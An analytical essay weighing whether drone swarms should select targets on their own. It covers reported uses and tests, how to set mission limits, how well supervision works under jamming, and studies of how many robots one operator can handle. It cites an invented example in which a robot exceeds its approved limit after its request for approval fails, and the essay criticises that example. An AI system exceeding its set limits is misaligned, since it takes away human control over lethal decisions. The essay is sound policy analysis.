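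The best-known claim has the weakest support. In March 2020, forces allied to Libya's UN-backed government routed the troops of Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. Majumdar Roy Choudhury, Aoun and colleagues (2021) wrote in their *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* to the UN Security Council that drones had hunted down the retreating troops. The passage, reproduced in the International Committee of the Red Cross case study *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, attributes the attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish loitering munition. It adds that those weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, in effect "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

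The "or" leaves open which machines made any particular attack. The sentence about programming describes an ability and doesn't identify anyone a Kargu-2 selected as a target. A press report in the AI Incident Database notes that the finding takes up only a brief part of a 548-page document. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. But according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*, STM described the drone as using machine learning to select and engage targets, and as able to work in groups of 20. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* calls the episode a "possible use", which seems right, since it is unknown whether a Kargu-2 selected anyone in Libya.

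The clearest public demonstration took place in Sweden in January 2026, as part of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors' ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition) programme. A single drone searched a test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by but did not step in. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320.

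The test is good evidence that a small drone can go from search to strike without a person approving the target, at least on a prepared range. TechRadar reports that the drone kept its connection throughout, so the test did not demonstrate this under real jamming. Tom's Hardware reports no combat use and no official order. In *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the drone's software supplier, Scaleout, calls coordination among several drones the "logical next step".

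Other reported swarms leave the choice of target with a person. In September 2025, the Ukrainian company Swarmer reportedly had its first success with one scout drone and two bombers. A single operator used the scout to find a target, and the bombers then attacked it automatically. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes AI as improving particular functions of Ukrainian drones but not yet making them fully autonomous.

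### Why let machines choose?

Suppose a mobile rocket launcher is hiding behind enemy lines. It drives out of a barn, fires at a city and is back under cover within a few minutes. No operator can mark it as a target before the drones take off, because nobody knows which barn it is in, and jamming cuts the link to the operator once they arrive. A drone that has to wait for approval will circle until its battery runs out, but one that can recognise and attack the launcher on its own might stop the next salvo.

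Terminal guidance can't solve this problem, because nobody has chosen a target. The launcher is a separate argument for letting machines select targets, and refusing to let them may lead to civilian deaths in the city. Scaleout makes the general argument about jammed surroundings, calling autonomy "not a luxury but a prerequisite for mission success". A cable can protect the link in some cases. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported in 2025 that both Russia and Ukraine had responded to trouble with AI drones by building more drones on fibre-optic cables. But the cable has to reach the target, and a person still has to control the drone from the other end.

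People are also scarce, so if each attack needs someone's approval, the number of trained operators limits the number of attacks, however many drones factories produce. A NATO major general quoted in UNIAN's *У НАТО заговорили про рої дронів під керуванням ШІ* expects attacks by thousands of drones under one human operator or one "mother" drone, and wants allied armies to adapt within five years. One person could hardly check thousands of targets during an attack. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, is working towards vast numbers of drones that fly and find targets on their own.

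Supporters also think that which side can advance will depend on swarms. *The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026) argues that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather forces for an attack, and that drone swarms can make attacks viable again if commanders have a clear plan for using them. An army that expects such an attack has a reason to want decisions made as fast as the enemy's.

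The humanitarian argument starts from the fact that soldiers get frightened and exhausted, and some want revenge, while software feels none of this. An armed force can also test a program thousands of times before using it and limit it to one type of target. A weapon that attacks only howitzers would ignore Ramos's figure at the upstairs window. Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier. If he is right, even an imperfect program could spare some civilians whom real soldiers would have shot.

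Automatic target recognition works best on targets with a distinctive appearance. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes software recognition of armoured vehicles and howitzers as very achievable, but adds that both armies rely on civilian vehicles for much of their transport. A better camera will not show which side is using a pickup. Attacks on armour can also go wrong. ISW describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Newer software may well do better, but a weapon that lands exactly where its software sends it can still kill the wrong people. The humanitarian claim therefore depends on correct identification as well as accurate steering.

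### Supporters who keep the operator

Some of the most forceful advocates of swarms don't ask for machines to select targets. In *NATO Drones: Swarm or Be Swarmed*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Fink and Westlake (2026) argue that drones must be able to navigate, exchange information and divide up tasks when jamming disrupts their links. Otherwise, they say, people must manage every drone separately and decisions take longer. But in the command centre they describe, the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision on whether to attack.

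Fink and Westlake write that they develop such systems, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. They say that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024. That is a lot of experience, but the figure doesn't show how many missions involved several drones working together or a machine choosing a target. They also give a warning that opponents of these systems might give: "Autonomy does not compensate for unreliable information; it can accelerate the consequences." For example, a swarm with an old map of enemy positions would attack the wrong places sooner.

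Their position shows that an armed force can accept much of the military case and still keep a person in the loop. If there are too few pilots, one operator can mark several targets and let software fly the drones. If the flight takes too long, the drones can wait near the battlefield, as Pasika's do. Even in the ALMA test, an operator could probably have checked the engineering vehicle before the strike, since the link was still working and up to two minutes remained after the search.

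The case for machine selection is strong in the smaller set of attacks that remain, like the one on the launcher, in which nobody can identify the target before launch, the link is down when the target appears, and waiting would mean losing it. This holds only if the target is as distinctive as a launcher or a radar. Machine selection is harder to accept when the argument for it is that an attack has too many targets for any feasible number of operators to check, because a commander can create that situation by releasing more drones than the staff can supervise.

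### If the enemy does it anyway

An obvious objection to the argument that enemies won't wait is that an army doesn't have to make the same choice as its enemy. If Russia sends out drones that attack people at a market, that gives other armies no reason to do the same. They still have a duty to spare civilians when the other side ignores it, and a weapon can be a bad idea even when an enemy has it.

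Supporters can reply that they claim only that the enemy's choice changes the consequences of refusing, not that it makes their own choice right. If one side's swarm attacks in seconds while the other side waits for approvals, the waiting side's soldiers die, and the civilians they were protecting may die too. An army also can't put off the question until it meets such a swarm, because training and procurement take years. Charter97's *Украина уже применят рои дронов в войне с Россией* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the CEPA article, concludes that NATO must prepare now, before it faces such systems on the battlefield.

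The reply is a good reason to build swarms, practise with them and learn to defend against them. It is a weaker reason to let them select targets, because an army can prepare in these ways and still require an operator's approval, as Fink and Westlake propose. To make a stronger case, supporters would have to show that requiring approval makes armies lose battles. The reports on the V2U suggest that it can find something to attack without help, but they don't yet show it beating a force whose operators choose their targets.

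The need for such swarms may also be less urgent than the slogans imply. CSIS found no confirmed combat use of the more ambitious swarms that Kronshtadt, a Russian drone manufacturer, had advertised since 2021. The NATO general said that Ukraine's own use of swarms was still limited. *Swarming Software’s Defence Industrial Implications*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes European start-ups still waiting for larger orders. Some Ukrainian analysts cited by The Straits Times in March 2026 thought that mature swarms of tens of drones were two or three years away, though the newspaper warned that progress could be faster. If the analysts are roughly right, NATO's armies have some time to measure what they lose by requiring human approval before they decide to give it up.

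## The case for setting limits in advance and supervising

A commander who can't approve every strike can still decide before launch what kind of object a swarm may attack, where, for how long and with how many weapons. The swarm picks its own targets within those limits, while a person watches and can halt it. Ship and base defences have worked roughly this way for decades, and supporters of the middle view would extend the arrangement to attacking swarms.

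Setting limits in advance is attractive for targets like the rocket launcher hidden in a barn. A commander could order a swarm to attack only rocket launchers, in one valley, for the next 30 minutes, with at most two drones. Nobody would need to know which barn the launcher is in.

### What each limit controls

The permitted *type of target* determines which mistakes the software can make. A swarm that may attack only transmitting radars has few chances to hit a civilian, while one that may attack "vehicles" could hit a school bus. This limit depends on how well the software recognises the type, and it does not protect a person standing next to a genuine target.

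The choice of *area* determines who might be there. A commander can study one valley and question scouts to find out whether anyone lives there. To stay inside the area, the drones have to know where they are, which gets harder when an enemy jams satellite navigation.

The *time* determines how much the place can change after the commander last looked at it. A road that was empty at noon may be full of refugees by two o'clock.

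The *number of weapons* limits the damage. Ten drones with one charge each can make at most ten strikes, even if every other limit fails. But Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) describes large four-rotor drones that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench. With drones like these, a commander would have to limit the number of bombs or attacks, not just the number of drones.

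A tight limit on targets, area or time can partly make up for a loose limit on the others. A swarm that hunts warships might search a wide stretch of sea for hours, because little else there looks like a warship, while one that hunts pickup trucks would need a small area, a short time and very good information about who drives there.

A single limit can be nearly useless. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. McAuliffe writes in *Lethal algorithms* that operators picked the general area and software selected the final strike point, at a petrol station. The physical evidence does not support that much certainty, but if the account is right, people limited the area in advance and apparently little else. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed that states make several such limits a legal duty.

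### Twenty minutes in open country, six hours over a town

Suppose a commander has ten drones that can fly for at least six hours. Their software looks for armoured vehicles, and it mistakes one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles for an armoured one. The commander could send the drones for 20 minutes over open country that scouts have just checked, or for six hours over a town. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic would work the same way with real ones.

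| | Open country | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Civilian vehicles the drones see | 5 | 3,000 |
| Civilian vehicles the software takes for armour, on average | 0.005 | 3 |
| What the commander knows at launch | Nearly everything in the area | What the town looked like before launch |
| What remains to decide after launch | Which armoured vehicle to attack first | Which vehicles are military, who is too close to them, whether a crew has surrendered, when to attack |

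In open country, about one mission in 200 would produce a false target. Over the town, the average mission would produce three. The software is the same, but the risk is 600 times higher because the mission lasts 18 times as long and about 33 times as many civilian vehicles pass each hour.

Even perfect recognition would not settle whether the swarm should attack a target in the town. A correctly identified armoured vehicle may be carrying wounded soldiers or standing outside a clinic. If the software has no way to judge such things, nobody considers them when the commander leaves the decision to the machine.

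Both missions have a supervisor and limits on the type of target, area, time and number of weapons, so you need to know the specific limits to judge how much a person decided. You also need to know them to assess any claim that a commander met the US requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" by setting limits.

### From control to command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) go further in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposing to replace the demand for meaningful human control over military robots with one for "meaningful human command". They use "control" to mean that an operator directly supervises a machine and can intervene, and "command" to mean something closer to the way an officer treats a trusted subordinate.

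Hepworth and colleagues base their model on mission command, a practice that began in the Prussian army and that NATO has adopted. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result wanted and the risks worth taking, and leaves the subordinate to decide how to carry it out. Robots would receive the same kind of orders. A robot could divide its mission into parts and hand them to other machines. It would also have the equivalent of a rank, to show which missions it was fit for.

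Hepworth and colleagues think supervision fails in war for two practical reasons. It needs a constant communications link, which the enemy can jam, and it makes the machine wait for a person, which loses the speed that makes it useful. Better screens or more staff wouldn't solve either problem. They accept that nobody may be able to predict what a robot will do in every situation, and want designers and commanders to shape its choices through constraints instead.

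They illustrate the idea with an invented story about a ground robot that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes the robot has proposed and tells it to ask before making any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust on the trail slows the robot, but this adds only 2 to 3 per cent, so it continues and reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The robot asks for approval, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

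This behaviour is sensible for an ambulance, since the soldier could die while the robot waited, but it would be alarming in a weapon. Suppose an armed swarm has permission to attack only inside one valley, and its target drives over the boundary just as the link fails. A swarm that applied the same rule as the ambulance would follow, because destroying the target was the purpose of the mission. It would cross the boundary when nobody could check the decision. Hepworth and colleagues do say that machines should act within certified bounds, but in their own example the robot exceeds one. An armed swarm would need limits that it can't relax itself, especially when it has lost contact.

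Hepworth and colleagues also rely too heavily on an invented story. An earlier assessment by Robert Bunker found that machines could meet several principles of mission command only in part, including understanding the commander's intent and using initiative. Hepworth and colleagues raise those ratings to "yes", with some qualifications, largely because the robot in the story meets those principles. Their paper is therefore a proposal for how command might work, without evidence that it does.

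In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) keeps the word "control" but examines what it depends on. His report reviews other people's research on civilian uses, mainly drone swarms in disaster response. He concludes that having a human in the loop isn't enough. He uses other researchers' list of what effective oversight requires, which is the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and appropriate intentions. A supervisor with a stop button has at most the first of these. A supervisor who can't tell what the swarm is about to attack, or who is too tired to care, isn't in control.

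Longo also says that control doesn't require a person to direct every drone's movements. People must control the mission's purpose and boundaries, the morally important classifications, and when the machine must consult someone, and they must be able to intervene "where feasible". This is close to what Hepworth and colleagues want from a commander. They criticize constant supervision, which Longo doesn't ask for.

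The remaining disagreement is about what human supervisors need. Longo wants designers to show operators the evidence against the software's conclusion and tell them what role they are playing at that moment. He also cites research that links passive monitoring with poorer awareness and less readiness to step in, which is a problem for any plan that has someone watch a swarm for six hours. His conditions seem harder to meet in war than in a flood, because an enemy will jam the link and try to deceive the sensors.

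### Who selected the targets in practice

In the Swedish test of January 2026, people set the limits and kept a pilot in reserve while the drone chose the target. This fits the middle view well, but TechRadar describes only one drone. In most tests and combat reports with several drones, a person selected the target.

The best-known American test took place on 8 January 2026 at Camp Blanding in Florida, early in the Swarm Forge programme. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) describes troops launching four first-person-view drones, some carrying plastic explosive, towards a column of inflatable tanks. A lead drone guided the other three to their targets, which blew up at almost the same time. A defence official said a single operator had commanded three armed drones, but didn't say whether or how the drones used AI.

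This was the three-target attack already mentioned. According to Auterion (2026), whose software flew the drones, the operator assigned all three targets and authorised the strikes. On that account, the test was point-and-click control, scaled up from one drone to three. The company calls the setting "contested, operationally realistic", which overstates its realism because the targets were a row of inflatable tanks.

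Auterion gives a similar account of a military exercise in which soldiers flew strike swarms after two hours' training. In one simulated attack, the operator found and designated four light vehicles, and the drones then carried out the attack without further input.

It is harder to tell whether a person is in the loop for Swarmer's group of one scout and two bombers. Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's chief executive in 2025, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "you set the target and the drones do the rest" (DroneXL, 2025). Ukrainska Pravda, citing the same newspaper, reports that the operator designates a search area and commands the drones to attack once the target is located. That could mean that the operator sees the target and then gives the order, which puts a person in the loop, or that the operator gives a standing order at the start to attack whatever the scout finds. The Decoder reports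 that the operator selects only the target area and authorises an attack.

Other evidence favours the first reading. The Straits Times describes an operator using the scout to find the target. Swarmer says that humans approve strikes, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. In May 2026 the company's new chief executive, Alex Fink, said that either pilots attack by hand or operators select the targets and the drones attack them. blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026) quotes what he told AFP about judging whether a target matters: "We don't want our systems to make that decision."

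The operator probably chose the target in Swarmer's attacks, while the drones determined which of them would strike and when. Nearly all the evidence comes from the company, which has reasons to sound both advanced and responsible. The attacks do show that a crew can let drones time a strike while still choosing the target itself.

Some armed forces are experimenting with more autonomy. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes Australian, American and British soldiers who programmed drone swarms on Salisbury Plain in England. The drones then picked out targets in woodland on their own. This is close to what the middle view recommends, because the humans did their work in advance, although picking out targets is different from attacking them.

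### When the limits go stale

People who want a human to choose every target argue that a commander who sets limits in advance can't foresee what will happen within them. Scouts may have seen an empty valley, but a family can drive into it ten minutes later. The commander's information may be hours old by the time of a strike, while someone who approves the strike from a live picture sees what was there seconds ago.

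The usual reply is to limit the attack to a short time and a small area, which works well where little changes. The commander can also make the permission expire. For example, a swarm might have to stop attacking after ten minutes unless someone looks at the area again and renews the order. The objection still holds in a busy street, because even ten minutes is too long there, and a commander who has to renew the order every few seconds might as well approve each strike.

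Supporters of freer swarms object that limits help the enemy. A launcher crew that guesses the limits can drive across the boundary or wait until the time runs out. But the crew has to guess correctly, and a launcher that spends the half hour in hiding isn't firing at the city. The commander can also set new limits for the next flight. Anyone who holds the middle view still has to accept that some targets will escape.

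Software on the drone could enforce some of the limits even when nobody is watching. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for engineering and operations, not weapons, in which learned AI models propose actions and a separate set of rules checks each important action against hard limits before it goes ahead. To enforce limits on a swarm's area, time and number of weapons, a similar check would need only a position, a clock and a counter. Bloomberg reported that in the separate Swarm Forge trial of June 2026, some drones proposed civilian pickups outside the area of operations as targets. A position check alone could have rejected those targets.

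Software is worst at enforcing limits on the type of target, which are the limits that matter most over a town. A rule that permits attacks only on armoured vehicles requires a way to identify them, and that will usually be the same kind of learned model that proposed the target. Grosvenor and colleagues warn that such a model can be wrong with high confidence in conditions it has never encountered, and that its own confidence can't serve as the check.

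### What a stop button can do

A supervisor is supposed to catch mistakes that the limits don't prevent. To do that, the supervisor has to notice each one, understand it and send an order that arrives in time.

The order can't arrive if the link is down. Jamming can bring it down, but a swarm can also overload its own network, as Straight Arrow News reports of early Swarmer missions. According to CHIP.pl, each drone in the Auterion system continues its task even after losing all contact with the operator. This is defensible in Florida, where a person had already chosen the three targets. But if a swarm were still searching for targets when the link failed, the same design would turn supervised autonomy into full autonomy.

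Even with a perfect link, the supervisor may have too little time. If ten drones dive on ten vehicles within one minute, the supervisor has six seconds for each. Realistically, the supervisor could then use the button only to save the ninth and tenth vehicles after seeing what happened to the first. Designers could have each drone announce its target and wait, say, 30 seconds before attacking. The delay would matter little against a parked tank, but a launcher might use it to get back under cover.

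Stopping part of a swarm can also go wrong. When one of Auterion's drones is lost, another takes over its target. If a supervisor calls off one drone and the others treat it as lost, another may attack the target the supervisor wanted to spare. The order has to cancel the target as well as call off the drone, and it has to reach the whole group. Scharre warned in 2015 that controllers would need training to know when stepping in makes the outcome worse. He also suggested orders for a whole swarm, such as to disperse, which would give a supervisor an option between watching and stopping everything.

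The most important choice is what the drones do when they lose contact with their supervisor. If they carry on, an enemy can end human supervision by jamming the link, but if they stop, the same jamming disarms the swarm, which defeats much of the purpose of building one. A commander can compromise by letting the drones continue for a few minutes after losing contact, but this only splits the risk between the people near the targets and the troops who need the attack to succeed.

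For this reason, the limits have to provide most of the protection. A supervisor is a useful extra safeguard when the link is good and the attack is slow. When a commander expects jamming, it is safer to limit the type of target, area, time and number of weapons as if nobody would be watching. By that standard, the 20 minutes in open country might well be acceptable, but the six hours over the town would not be, even with someone watching a screen with a stop button.

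## How much time the human decision costs

If targets escape while an operator decides, requiring an operator is a military disadvantage. But an attack involves several delays, and removing the operator from the decision eliminates only some of them.

### Where the minutes go

Suppose a drone crew is hunting a single armoured vehicle. The times in the table are invented to show how the delays might compare.

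| Delay | Time | If software selected the target |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the vehicle | 20 minutes | Stays |
| Sending the picture to the operator | 1 second | Goes |
| Judging what the picture shows | 15 seconds | Shrinks to the software's processing time |
| Getting authority to attack | 2 minutes | Goes, because the commander gave it before launch |
| Marking the vehicle and pressing the button | 2 seconds | Goes |
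| Flying to the vehicle | 3 minutes | Stays |

The operator's part of the attack takes 18 seconds: two for the click and the rest for sending and judging the picture. That is about 1 per cent of the whole attack, which takes a little over 25 minutes. Search and flight take 23 minutes, and a drone that selected its own target would still have to do both.

Getting permission to attack takes an operator much longer than judging the picture. An autonomous drone avoids this delay because its commander gives permission before launch. The commander could also give an operator permission in advance, for example to attack any armoured vehicle in one valley. The attack would then be almost as quick as an autonomous one, and a person would still choose the target. An army that finds its approvals slow should probably examine its chain of command first.

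Nobody approved the target in the Swedish test of January 2026. A 15-second human check would have made the mission only about 5 per cent longer.

The operator can also decide while the drone is flying. If a drone sets off towards a suspicious object immediately and the flight takes three minutes, an operator who needs 15 seconds to judge the object adds no delay. Ukraine's Pasika drones save time in a similar way by circling nearby until an operator picks a target. However, if the operator decides early in the flight, the picture they relied on is minutes old at impact. Deciding later allows them to use a more recent picture, but requires a link that still works close to the target.

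### When seconds lose a target

Waiting for a human decision loses a target only if the target disappears after a machine acting alone would have hit it but before the approved strike arrives. This can happen with a mobile rocket launcher that fires and then drives back into its barn.

Suppose that launchers stay in the open for anything up to five minutes, with every length of time equally likely, and that a drone is 60 seconds' flight away. If the drone sets off as soon as a launcher appears, it arrives in time for 80 per cent of them. If it waits for a 15-second check before setting off, the share falls to 75 per cent. If the operator then needs another two minutes to get authority, the share falls to 35 per cent. If the drone flies during the decision instead, it arrives in time for 80 per cent with the check alone and 55 per cent with the extra two minutes.

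In this example, the delay from the check alone lets one launcher in 20 escape, which matters if the launchers are firing at a city. The delay from requesting authority lets another eight escape.

Incoming missiles leave the least time. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and comes into view 9 kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds. If an interceptor needs 15 of those seconds to reach it, an operator has time for one 12-second check, but not to check a second missile that arrives with the first. Waiting for a click in that case could get a ship's crew killed, so there is a strong argument for supervised defences that fire by themselves.

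A vehicle parked in a wood overnight will still be there after people spend ten minutes debating whether to attack it. Deciding faster has no benefit in this case, and the extra time gives someone a chance to notice a red cross marking it as a medical vehicle.

### How many robots one person can handle

The delay grows when one operator looks after several robots, because a robot may have to wait its turn. Researchers call the number of robots one person can handle at once *fan-out*. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military swarms, credits Olsen and Goodrich with proposing this measure in 2003. The measure uses *neglect time*, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and *interaction time*, which is how long the operator needs to deal with it.

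Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot needs 15 seconds of attention and can then manage alone for 60 seconds, fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. While the first robot manages alone, the operator can attend to the four others for 15 seconds each and return to the first just as it needs help again.

Another version of the formula adds *waiting time*, when a robot needs help but isn't getting any yet, perhaps because the operator is still working out what the robot was doing.

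Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, each robot takes up 30 seconds instead of 15, and fan-out falls to 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3. The operator can handle two fewer robots even though they fly as well as before, so a clearer screen could help as much as a better autopilot.

*FleetScape* (2026), a study of civilian inspection drones, chose its fleet sizes using a simpler version of the formula, which divides the average time between interactions by the time each one takes. In pilot studies, the average time between interactions was about 263 seconds. Taking manual control after a collision warning or a loss of satellite navigation took about 38 seconds, including five to understand the situation. If every interaction took that long, one person could handle about seven drones. The study tested fleets of five, ten and fifteen.

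Experiments with people have found limits of a similar size. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes work by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites a range of eight to twelve. *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and Qu, 2011) quotes a review that put the plateau between four and "9+", depending on the robots' autonomy and the surroundings.

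Orders to a whole group can raise these numbers greatly. If one 15-second order sends ten robots to search a street, each robot takes only 1.5 seconds of the operator's time, and the same formula gives a fan-out of 41. But this works only when one decision covers the whole group. An operator can send ten drones down a street with one order, or aim five at one tank, as in Maryland. If the ten drones find ten different vehicles, somebody still has to look at each one. An operator may be able to fly 40 drones but judge targets for only a few of them.

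### Twenty targets at once

Fan-out is based on averages, so it can miss queues of robots waiting for help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots to handle objects, estimates how busy one person would be helping ten robots. In the most demanding of its four tasks, each robot needed 42 seconds of help in about 23 minutes of work, so ten robots would take up 31 per cent of the operator's time. The paper warns that such averages put no limit on how many robots call for help at once or how long they wait.

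An attack can easily present more targets than one operator can judge in time. Suppose that 20 possible targets appear together, each stays in view for 90 seconds, and an operator needs 12 seconds to judge each one. One operator would need 240 seconds to judge all 20, and would finish only seven before the targets disappeared. Four operators who split the list would finish in 60 seconds.

The delay in this case depends mostly on how many operators the army has assigned, but also on the targets arriving together. If a new target appeared every 12 seconds, a single operator could keep up without a queue, at least until they got tired.

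The order of the queue matters too. If five of the 20 targets are about to disappear and the others are parked, one operator can deal with the urgent five in the first 60 seconds without losing any targets. Software could sort the queue, but it would then influence which vehicles a person looks at while there is still time to attack them.

One operator could also get through the list in 60 seconds by spending three seconds on each target, but approvals that quick would hardly count as decisions.

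### One person and more than a hundred robots

Researchers have measured how people cope with many robots, but none of the experiments described here involved lethal decisions under fire. The largest was OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its final trial was in November 2021, in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base.

According to Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*, one person in a virtual-reality headset directed 130 real drones and ground robots and 30 simulated ones. The operator gave orders to groups, such as to survey a building, rather than marking a target for each robot, and software worked out which robots should go and how. The magazine is therefore using the phrase loosely when it suggests that commanding swarms in war could become "as easy as point and click".

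The other main team in OFFSET also relied on group orders. *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes a map on which the operator draws a symbol for a task. Software breaks the task into simple steps, and the robots bid for them, much as in the auction with three robots and three targets. The operator can also limit the bidding to particular robots by circling them.

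Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of the two people who took turns commanding the first team's swarm. They answer the question in their title with "Yes!" The commanders wore chest straps that recorded heart rate and breathing. An algorithm combined these readings with speech and noise levels to estimate the commander's overall workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3 per cent) were in the overload range.

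That average covers quiet periods as well as busy ones. When important visitors came to watch, the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes that day showed overload. The longest overload in the trial lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the commander was struggling with a failing communications network. That is a small part of a three-hour shift, but it is about as long as the entire queue of 20 targets lasts.

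Workload depended on the kind of order as well as the number of robots. In an interview in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says that launching a prepared plan caused no visible change in workload, while workload rose as a commander composed a new order. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when they had to keep composing specific orders. Requiring one person to make a fresh decision about every target is therefore likely to increase their workload, since those decisions are more like new orders than like launching a plan.

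The "Yes!" calls for caution for several reasons. Both commanders had helped build the system. Rain moved one day's shifts into a hotel conference room, where the commanders used only virtual vehicles. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with an existing model, even though looking at a display was a large part of the job. On the main measurement days, a commander had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus virtual ones. The shift with the most real vehicles, 140, had two commanders.

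The targets were also far easier to identify than real ones, because printed square codes stood for enemies, civilians and bombs. A robot's software read the code, looked up its meaning and responded, and the robots "neutralised" enemies over Bluetooth. Nobody had to work out whether a person was a soldier or a civilian. The trial is good evidence that one trained person can supervise the movements of roughly 90 robots, but it doesn't show how many targets that person could judge.

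### Smaller experiments

The older RoboLeader study is closer to point-and-click control. Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory asked 28 people to trap a slow-moving truck with four simulated ground robots. In the manual version, participants plotted each robot's route. In two half-automated versions, they chose where a robot should go and the software planned the route. In the version called "fully automated", the software proposed the destinations and routes, and participants could accept, change or reject them.

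People trapped the truck 63 per cent of the time by hand and an average of 89 per cent with the software's help. The highest success rate, 96 per cent, came from a half-automated version in which people picked the destinations. The fully automated version reached 86 per cent, though it did best on a more detailed score of how well the robots had blocked the truck's escape. A person could have the final say in every version, so the study shows a benefit from automating the driving and planning, but not from removing the person.

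The participants also had to spot armed insurgents in the robots' video feeds. They found 61 to 64 per cent of them whichever version they used, so software that made the driving easier did not make them better at noticing targets. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people found significantly fewer targets with eight robots than with four. The truck moved at only about 3 miles an hour, and Chen and colleagues thought the software might have helped more with a faster one.

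*Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, a study from about 2023 by Popović, Schlafly and colleagues, had 16 people play a game in which they collected treasure while enemies chased them. Three simulated drones flew overhead and warned of people nearby. The eight players with less video-game experience scored best when the drones chose where to fly, which seems at first to support full autonomy.

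The result is weaker than it sounds, because full autonomy did significantly better than only one alternative, in which the player had to draw a path for each drone. Across all the versions, the type of control made no statistically significant difference to the novices' scores (p = 0.12). The eight experienced players did slightly better when they shared control with the drones, but that difference wasn't significant either. The drones couldn't tell an enemy from a passer-by, even when they flew themselves, so the player always made the distinction that matters most in the argument about weapons.

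The surroundings also affect the comparison. *Human-Swarm Interaction*, a 2013 study by Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, compared how well 32 people and several autonomous programs guided swarms of 50 to 200 simulated robots searching for information. Even simple programs beat the people on open ground, but those programs did much worse among obstacles, while the people did about equally well in both settings. This fits the general pattern in arguments about autonomous weapons, in which machines look best in simple places, although the study was about where to send robots and did not involve choosing whom to attack.

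### When the delay is in the link

Some of the delay that people blame on the operator comes from communications. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) tested this with 21 people, who each guided 40 simulated robots in search of 40 coloured targets. In one version, orders took ten seconds to reach the swarm and the picture took another ten seconds to come back, so operators waited 20 seconds to see the effect of an order.

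With no delay, people found 19.86 targets on average. With the delay, they found 16.71, a drop of about 16 per cent. When a display showed them where each robot would probably be 20 seconds later, the average with the delay rose to 18.86. This was not significantly different from the result with no delay. The display recovered about two-thirds of the loss without any change in the people, the kinds of decision they made or the delay.

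This would be harder in an attack. The display extended each robot's current course at a constant speed, and it only had to predict the movements of the operator's own robots. An enemy driver can brake or turn off the road, and a civilian can step out of a doorway. A display can help an operator steer robots despite a 20-second delay, but it can't show who has walked up to the target during the delay.

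The experiment also showed that acting faster isn't always better. Walker and colleagues call the benefit of leaving a swarm alone while it settles after an order *neglect benevolence*. Their robots needed time to converge on a common direction, and each new order disturbed them again, so an operator who keeps clicking can slow a swarm down. People gave about 28 orders per session without the delay and 18 with it, and the slower pace left the swarm more closely connected.

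### Six people for one drone

Staffing is a stronger argument for autonomy than the time a single click takes. CSIS and The Straits Times both report that even the smallest drone needs up to six people, unless it flies a pre-programmed path. At that rate, 20 drones need up to 120 people, so an army short of soldiers has good reason to want drones that need fewer.

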